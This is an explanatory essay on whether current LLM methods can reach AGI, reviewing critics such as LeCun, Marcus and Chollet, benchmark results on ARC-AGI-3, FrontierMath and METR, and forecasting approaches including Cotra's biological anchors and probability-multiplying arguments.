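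Long-term planning means choosing actions whose results come much later, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. The Infobae columnist, who builds AI systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of the middle of a long job, or mark the job as finished without checking anything.

Another common complaint is that LLMs learn which things usually follow others without learning the causes. A falling barometer often precedes rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain, and a system needs a causal model to know that. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. It gave sensible routes between two points but did very badly when it had to make a detour, because it hadn't learned a reliable map. This shows that a system can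 make good predictions despite having a poor model of the world, although a system trained only on directions is weak evidence about one that has also read atlases and can write a route-finding program.

People also learn from few examples. A child can learn a new card game in a couple of rounds, while an LLM trains on trillions of tokens. But the child already has years of experience, and a trained LLM can often follow a new pattern after seeing it two or three times in its context window.

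### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks several of these gaps have the same source. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, and at a conference in July 2026 he explained why he considers LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI Labs is building world models, which are systems that predict how a situation will change, especially as a result of their own actions.

He illustrates the problem with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported in November 2026. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

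16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation shows that vision, like text, is a large source of data, but not that visual data is necessary. Each moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so 100 terabytes of it may contain much less new information than 100 terabytes of text. Children who are born blind also become generally intelligent, though touch and hearing teach them about the physical world. The leading companies already train on images and sound as well as text.

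LeCun's more technical objection concerns how models predict. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of a frame's detail is unpredictable and unimportant. When someone knocks a glass off a table, a viewer can easily predict that it will break but not where each splinter will land. A program that must predict every pixel uses much of its computation on the splinters. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that LeCun dismissed pixel prediction as a false problem in a September 2026 lecture.

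His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what comes next. In a version that includes actions, training works roughly like this:

1. A network called an encoder, E, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, s = E(x).
2. An encoder does the same for the later scene y, giving s′ = E(y).
3. A second network, P, predicts the later summary from the present one, the action a, and a variable z for whatever the system could not observe: ŝ = P(s, a, z).
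4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error ‖ŝ − s′‖², the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one.

The encoder can leave out the splinters, since predicting them badly would only raise the error. But it could also give every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero and the system useless. Training therefore needs an extra rule, for example that summaries must vary between scenes.

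To plan, the system starts from its summary of the present state, s₀, and uses its model to predict the results of different action sequences, so that s₁ = P(s₀, a₁), s₂ = P(s₁, a₂) and so on. It picks the sequence whose final state has the lowest cost C, which measures distance from the goal. It then carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. An LLM can also write out a plan, but LeCun wants the comparison of predicted outcomes built into the machine. 蒋 quotes him as saying that he cannot imagine a true agent that cannot foresee the consequences of its actions.

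The method has had some success with robots. In 2025 Meta trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory should pick up objects and put them down. That is impressively little robot data, but the task is far from most economically valuable work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is also wary of the term "world model". She has said that it has come to stand for everything current systems lack, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

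LeCun has also argued since 2023 that LLMs cannot be reliable over long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that n tokens are all acceptable is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake on each token, its chance of making none is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The calculation is right, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Models now routinely check their work and go back to revise it, and training can lower the error rate.

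LeCun's claims are narrower than "dead end" suggests. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. He drew his examples of failure from the physical world: a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. If he is right only about physical tasks, an LLM could still meet a definition of AGI limited to cognitive tasks, such as Google's.

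### Marcus, Chollet, Karpathy and Sutskever

Gary Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. They estimate what is plausible, whereas a symbolic program applies exact rules. Someone who knows the rule for long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, but a network trained on examples may fail on numbers longer than those in its training data. In a 2022 article, Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbolic programs, an approach usually called neurosymbolic AI.

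François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system may be highly skilled because its makers trained it on nearly everything, but he regards intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). According to the news site The Decoder, he proposes instead a program that solves each new problem by assembling pieces from a library of reusable ideas, much as a software engineer uses existing code. The program would add any useful new pieces it discovers to the library. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build such a system.

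Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that agents could not remember what people told them or use computers well enough, and he thought engineers could solve these problems with a lot of work. He also criticized reinforcement learning. If a model writes two pages of reasoning and gets the right answer, a simple version of this training makes every step more likely, including the mistaken ones, because it is based only on the answer being right.

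Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel a month later that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thought models generalise much worse than people, which would explain why they do well on tests but repeat mistakes in ordinary use. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but may have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He expected a system that learns like a human within five to twenty years.

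Karpathy and Sutskever spoke before the 2026 models came out. Neither said that digital computers or GPUs were the obstacle, and both expected the missing pieces to arrive within the careers of people now in the field.

### Puzzles that models have not seen before

Chollet's tests come closest to measuring what these critics say is missing. In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the system has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be that shapes fall as if under gravity, or that only the largest shape remains. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version, in May 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

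Size alone does not explain success on such puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters that the company trained on ARC data in about four hours on one GPU. It solved about 76 per cent of the public tasks in the first version, but only 17 per cent in the second. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network and solved 13.33 per cent of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2. Combined with a neural system, it reached 31.53 per cent on a contest leaderboard. A specialised program can therefore do fairly well on this kind of test without being able to do unrelated tasks, such as answering an email. This makes passing the test much weaker evidence about a system's abilities than failing it, which exposes a weakness.

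ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to pass with a specialised trick. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out each game's rules and goal, and plan how to reach that goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the median person who completed the level. The best model scored 0.50 per cent at its release. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

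Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories (compaction).

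OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the test harness matters for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

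| Model | Games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness and the same kind of games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the standard harness.

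The adapter keeps and summarises the model's own work, and contains no rules for the games or program for solving them. Most of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness therefore came from forgetting, so a low score there is poor evidence that an LLM cannot model an unfamiliar world. But the shortfall also supports the complaint about memory, because Astra depends on engineers to preserve what it has worked out. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. The adapter's memory also lasts for only one game, so even a score of 99.9 per cent does not show that a model can steadily improve at a job over several months.

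The evidence on learning from few examples is stronger. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His foundation still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

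An unverified result suggests that Astra may not be exceptional. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, says the older Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16 per cent without it. If the result is correct, models had more of the required ability well before September 2026 than their standard scores implied.

### Hard mathematics and long tasks

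Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only one that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not quite comparable, because 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems had errors that the correction addressed. But even if the same share of the original Tier 4 had been faulty, a perfect solver would have scored about 58 per cent, so errors can explain only a small part of the rise.

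Open problems are a better safeguard against memorised answers because nobody has written the answers down. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in a newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, at up to $300 an attempt, and that no other model solved any. In November 2026, the commentator thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. About a year earlier, a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had thought such a result unlikely even by 2040.

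If the proof stands, it is very hard to argue that LLMs only recombine what they have read. The proof is weaker evidence of how well LLMs can do work that nobody can check mechanically. LeCun and Marcus both expect LLMs to be strongest in mathematics and similar fields.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to find the task length, measured by how long the people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates this "50 per cent time horizon" at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR adjusted its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth, but this is small compared with the roughly two-hundredfold rise from GPT-4 to Claude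 Opus 4.6.

These results count against LeCun's argument from accumulating errors. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate and always ruined the task, a 200-fold longer horizon would mean that models now make them about 1/200 as often per hour of work. Under the same assumption, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, which would explain why users still complain.

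An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours" in spring 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements show very fast progress on tasks of up to about two working days, but they do not show whether models can plan over weeks or months.

### Flawed tests and rejected research

High scores can mislead if models have seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith use SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, as their main example. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions without looking them up, which strongly suggests the solutions were in their training data.

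Leaked solutions inflate models' scores, while tests that reject correct programs lower them. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so an honest programmer with perfect skills might have scored no more than about 84 per cent. Top models were already scoring near 80 per cent. Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a newer version with unpublished code, started at about 23 per cent. Its tasks are also longer and harder, however, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that this explains some of the difference.

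They describe similar problems with other tests. When researchers hid incorrect options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such leaks in all conditions. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result, which will be partly due to luck if they test enough versions.

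All this is good reason to distrust individual scores, especially on older tests whose answers are public. But it cannot explain the results on unpublished games or open mathematical problems, so Landgrebe and Smith's audit weakens the case for scaling less than it would have in 2024.

More serious evidence that scaling is not enough comes from tasks with no clear test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra, but judging which experiment is worth doing is closer to most professional work than solving a puzzle with a fixed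 answer.

OpenAI's own experience supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, it announced an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. An agent that needs help can still save a great deal of time, but it does not yet do the researcher's job.

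Newer models have not settled the question. Thezvi's *AI #192* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a revised index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October 2026, before the public could use the model. In December, thezvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in several ways. That is one user's opinion, though it fits Sutskever's complaint that test scores and practical value have diverged.

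### Where the present method ends

Marcus now says that the companies have quietly adopted his approach. In an interview that Infobae covered in November 2026, he claimed that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programming, while telling the public that they only make the models bigger. He blames pride and investors' preference for a simple story. The software around Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, became public by accident in March 2026 and had more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

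The number of lines of code is a poor guide to where a system's ability comes from, because the model's knowledge is in its parameters. The content of the rules is a better guide. In the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers wrote a specialist's knowledge into the rules by hand. A modern harness mostly handles permissions, tools and memory, and contains no rules about medicine or tax law. The whole system is a hybrid, as Marcus says, but its expertise doesn't come from hand-written rules.

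The notes that Astra kept during ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar difficulty. It invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record the game's state and plan moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. The notes do support his view that symbols help a machine to reason. But if the network learned to invent the notation during ordinary training, engineers did not have to build in symbolic machinery, which would support the case for scaling. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and he says the key question is how robust the ability is.

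According to The Decoder's summary, Chollet argues that making models bigger had stopped producing real gains in intelligence, and that large models such as GPT-4.5 lagged far behind people on his tests. He says progress came in 2024 with "test-time adaptation", in which a system adapts to a problem while working on it. He therefore expects AGI sooner than he used to, even though he thinks scaling failed.

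Who was right depends on how much the phrase "present methods" covers.

| What counts as the present method | What results to late 2026 suggest |
|---|---|
| Pretraining larger models on more text | Probably not enough; the sceptics of 2024 were largely right |
| Pretraining with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning | Much stronger than most sceptics expected, especially where a program can check the answer; unproven elsewhere |
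| The same models with tools, stored notes and agent software | Enough for many bounded tasks; still weak at open-ended research, and untested at learning a job over months |
| Any large neural network on GPUs | Few of these critics would rule it out, since LeCun's own proposal is one |

The second and third rows describe what companies do, so they are the fairest reading of the question in 2026. On that reading, the claim that LLMs cannot learn unfamiliar rules from a little experience now looks wrong, at least for small, orderly worlds. Continual learning is the most serious remaining gap, because none of the results above required it.

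Solving that problem might not settle the argument. Suppose a company finds a way to update an LLM's parameters every night without making it forget. Amodei could call this more training, while Sutskever could call it the research breakthrough he was waiting for. Predictions about what AI will be able to do are easier to judge. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do ten specified tasks, by any method. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no system had yet succeeded at any of them.

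## How feasibility judgements enter forecasts of AGI's arrival

To account for a doubt about present learning methods, someone forecasting AGI's arrival has to judge how likely the doubt is to be right and how long AGI would take if it is.

### The weighted sum

The forecaster starts by listing hypotheses about what AGI requires, exactly one of which must be true. Each gets a weight w, the probability that it is the true one, and the weights add up to 1. For each hypothesis the forecaster also estimates p(t), the chance that AGI will exist by year t if that hypothesis is true. The forecast is then

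P(AGI by t) = w₁ × p₁(t) + w₂ × p₂(t) + … + wₙ × pₙ(t).

The weights are judgements about feasibility, and the values of p(t) are judgements about speed. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an optimist and a sceptic agree on the chance of AGI by 2035 under each hypothesis and disagree only about the weights.

| Hypothesis | Chance of AGI by 2035 if true | Optimist's weight | Sceptic's weight |
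|---|---|---|---|
| Present learning methods are enough | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| AGI needs new methods but can run on present chips | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| AGI needs new hardware | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| No digital machine can reach AGI | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| **Forecast for 2035** | | **54%** | **19%** |

The optimist's forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.07 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.541. The same sum with the sceptic's weights gives 0.185. More than half of the sceptic's total comes from the chance that researchers find new methods in time, so the sceptic's forecast depends more on the speed of research than the optimist's does. If the chance of AGI by 2035 under that hypothesis were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the sceptic's forecast would rise by ten percentage points and the optimist's by six.

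Doubt about whether digital machines can be intelligent at all hardly affects the forecast for 2035. If the sceptic dropped this doubt and moved its 15 per cent to the hypothesis that AGI needs new hardware, the forecast would rise by only 0.3 points. Moving it to present methods would add 12 points. The doubt matters more over the long run, because a 15 per cent weight on "never" caps the forecast at 85 per cent for any date.

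### How evidence changes the weights

Under Bayes's rule, a forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of seeing the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose a model does well on a new kind of test, and this result was three times likelier if present methods are enough than if any of the other hypotheses is true. The sceptic's weight on present methods becomes

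(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90) = 0.30 / 1.20 = 0.25.

The other three weights shrink to 0.42, 0.21 and 0.125, and the forecast for 2035 rises from 19 to 29 per cent.

The optimist's weight on present methods rises from 0.60 to 0.82, and the forecast from 54 to 68 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet their forecasts are now 39 points apart instead of 35. After three independent results of this strength, the gap would narrow to 15 points, with the sceptic at 63 per cent and the optimist at 78. But independent results are hard to find, since one model's high scores on two similar tests are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

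People also disagree about the factor of three. Marcus and a supporter of scaling, for example, could draw opposite conclusions from the notation that GPT-6 Astra invented. No evidence can change a weight of exactly 0 or 1. Someone who was certain of Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion would forecast a zero chance of AGI for every year and would have no reason to revise that forecast.

### Dates that assume AGI will arrive

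Many published dates leave out the possibility that AGI never comes. The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to its expert panel in April and May 2026, and the median answer was 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition required AI to outperform top-tenth professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. But the institute's own report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), attaches a condition to the date. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year if that happens. So

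P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

Taking 2050 as the year by which AGI has even odds of arriving therefore overstates the probability by about ten percentage points. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50), which must be later than 2050.

Forecasts that assume AGI will arrive by a certain date can hide far larger disagreements. Suppose two experts both give 2050 as their median arrival date if AGI arrives before 2100, but one puts the chance of it arriving by 2100 at 95 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. Their chances of AGI by 2050 are then about 48 and 15 per cent. The second expert has no unconditional median date this century, because they put the chance of AGI by 2100 below 50 per cent.

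The figure of 40 per cent is also approximate because it is the product of two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95, 80 and 30 per cent, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20, 90 and 50 per cent. The medians are again 80 and 50, but multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 19, 72 and 15 per cent, with a median of 19. Multiplying the medians works well if the panellists who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. That seems plausible, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

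### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built an influential forecast that works like the weighted sum. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, concerns transformative AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. She estimated how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford it.

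Nobody knew the amount, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives the medians and weights.

| Anchor | Compute needed, by analogy | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
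| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
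| None of these | More than every anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The brain estimates behind these anchors resemble Carlsmith's. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra set the median for the lifetime anchor much higher, partly because human-designed machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

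The three neural-network anchors differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model has improved it. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered this delay, the effective horizon length, the largest uncertainty in the report. It ranges from one second to a billion seconds of experience.

To estimate when training would become affordable, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest national economy. Combining these trends with the anchors gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent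 by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

Cotra's 10 per cent for "none of these" covers the possibility that training needs far more compute than every anchor suggests, not the possibility that AI fails. The report has no separate hypothesis that deep learning lacks something more compute cannot supply. A reader who gave the approach a one-in-four chance of working would reduce the model's 47 per cent probability by 2050 to about 12 per cent (0.25 × 0.47), then add whatever they expected from other methods. Cotra acknowledged that the model's probabilities could be too low for distant dates, because researchers would probably find other routes, and too high for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation.

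### What later data did to the anchors

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but their efficiency had tripled annually. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other.

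OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, with about 10²³ FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10¹¹ times as large. Under the earlier assumptions, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year. By a rough calculation, it would take about 21 years to reach the anchor, even without the limits that Cotra put on later growth. At the observed rate of 10.7-fold a year, it would take about 11. Revising one poorly researched number therefore moved the date by about a decade, though beliefs about brains had not changed.

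At the new rate of a threefold efficiency gain each year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 were worth roughly 10²⁹ FLOP by 2020 methods, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Unless Grok 4 was transformative, that anchor now deserves less than its 5 per cent weight. The short-horizon anchor's median is still about 800 times Grok 4's adjusted figure, so it is too early to rule that anchor out. Astral Codex Ten does rule it out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds.

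Hardware limits make the larger anchors harder to reach. To reach 10⁴¹ by continuing the present trend, developers would need training runs that use more than a million times as much actual computation as Grok 4's, far more than present power supplies could support. In the weighted sum, this limit lowers p(t) for the evolution anchor but doesn't change the anchor's weight.

Some early criticisms of Cotra's calculation look better than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, which has not happened so far. But he also argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers would look for something better if it didn't. This implies a higher p(t) for the hypothesis that AGI needs new methods, and the argument still holds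 if scaling fails. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for quantities such as the growth in efficiency, which made the result look more certain than it was.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a far lower figure by multiplying probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They believed that AGI was possible and even likely in the long run. Their paper answered a contest question about AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. They took the question to mean that such AI must already be in large-scale use by 2043.

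Each probability in their list assumes that the conditions above it have come true.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
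| Regulation does not stop it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not stop it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions do not stop it | 95% | 0.40% |

The 95 per cent chance that no depression delays AGI past 2043 assumes that a depression happens once every 200 years, or has about a 10 per cent chance of happening in 20 years, and that it would have an even chance of causing such a delay. The estimate for war mostly concerns Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips. The delay caused by AI would come from an expensive superintelligence that might advise people to slow down.

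The lowest probability, 16 per cent for cost, depends on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second and thought AGI would probably need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They judged chips of the time to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expected at most a hundredfold improvement in 15 years. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, an hour of the necessary computing already costs about 75 cents. If performance per dollar kept growing at the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI measured, it would improve about 400-fold in 15 years.

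Someone who accepts Carlsmith's view might therefore put the cost factor at 80 per cent, which would raise the total fivefold, to 2.0 per cent. Certainty about cost would raise it only to 2.5 per cent, because nine other factors remain. If all five technical conditions were certain, the total would still be only 38 per cent, because of the chances of regulation, war and other disruptions.

The forecast also depends on how AGI is defined. A forecast of when AGI first exists, limited to cognitive work, would not require robots or a huge expansion of chip production. Removing those two factors changes the published estimate to 1.4 per cent, and also setting the chance of low cost at 80 per cent brings it to 7 per cent. The contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent.

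The usual criticism of such a list is that its length almost guarantees a low probability. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each give 11 per cent, and ten with 90 per cent each give 35. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make this point themselves, and add that a forecaster can go wrong by leaving out other routes to the same result or by using a step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. If two steps each have an even chance but always succeed or fail together, their joint chance is 50 per cent, whereas multiplying their ordinary probabilities gives 25.

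They deny making either error, and some of their numbers do reflect earlier success. For example, they assume that companies would build chip factories much faster than they do now if AGI were on the way. But it's hard to assume earlier success consistently through ten steps. If researchers had invented AGI that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour, large numbers of these machines could work on robot design, so 60 per cent for robots looks low. The paper says that AGI would probably speed up robotics but does not show how much of the 60 per cent comes from this. The list of steps is most useful for finding where two people disagree, and much less reliable for estimating the final probability.

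### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its forecasts use three milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep instead of its human software engineers if it had to choose between them. A superhuman AI researcher would be worth more to the company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third, "top-expert-dominating AI", would be at least as good as the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is the closest of the three to AGI.

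Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, describe a simple way to date the automated coder. If AI now makes engineers u₀ times as fast, the milestone needs a speed-up of u*, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. The present speed-up is uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its method biased these figures downwards, and Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other numbers fixed, a present speed-up of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and one of 4 moves it to September 2027.

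The project's full model is more elaborate, and it assumes feasibility. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100 per cent, so every simulated future eventually reaches full automation of coding. AI Futures Project argues that it would be unrealistic for people to remain better at some coding tasks for ever. This assumption is like giving all the weight in the invented example above to hypotheses under which AGI arrives.

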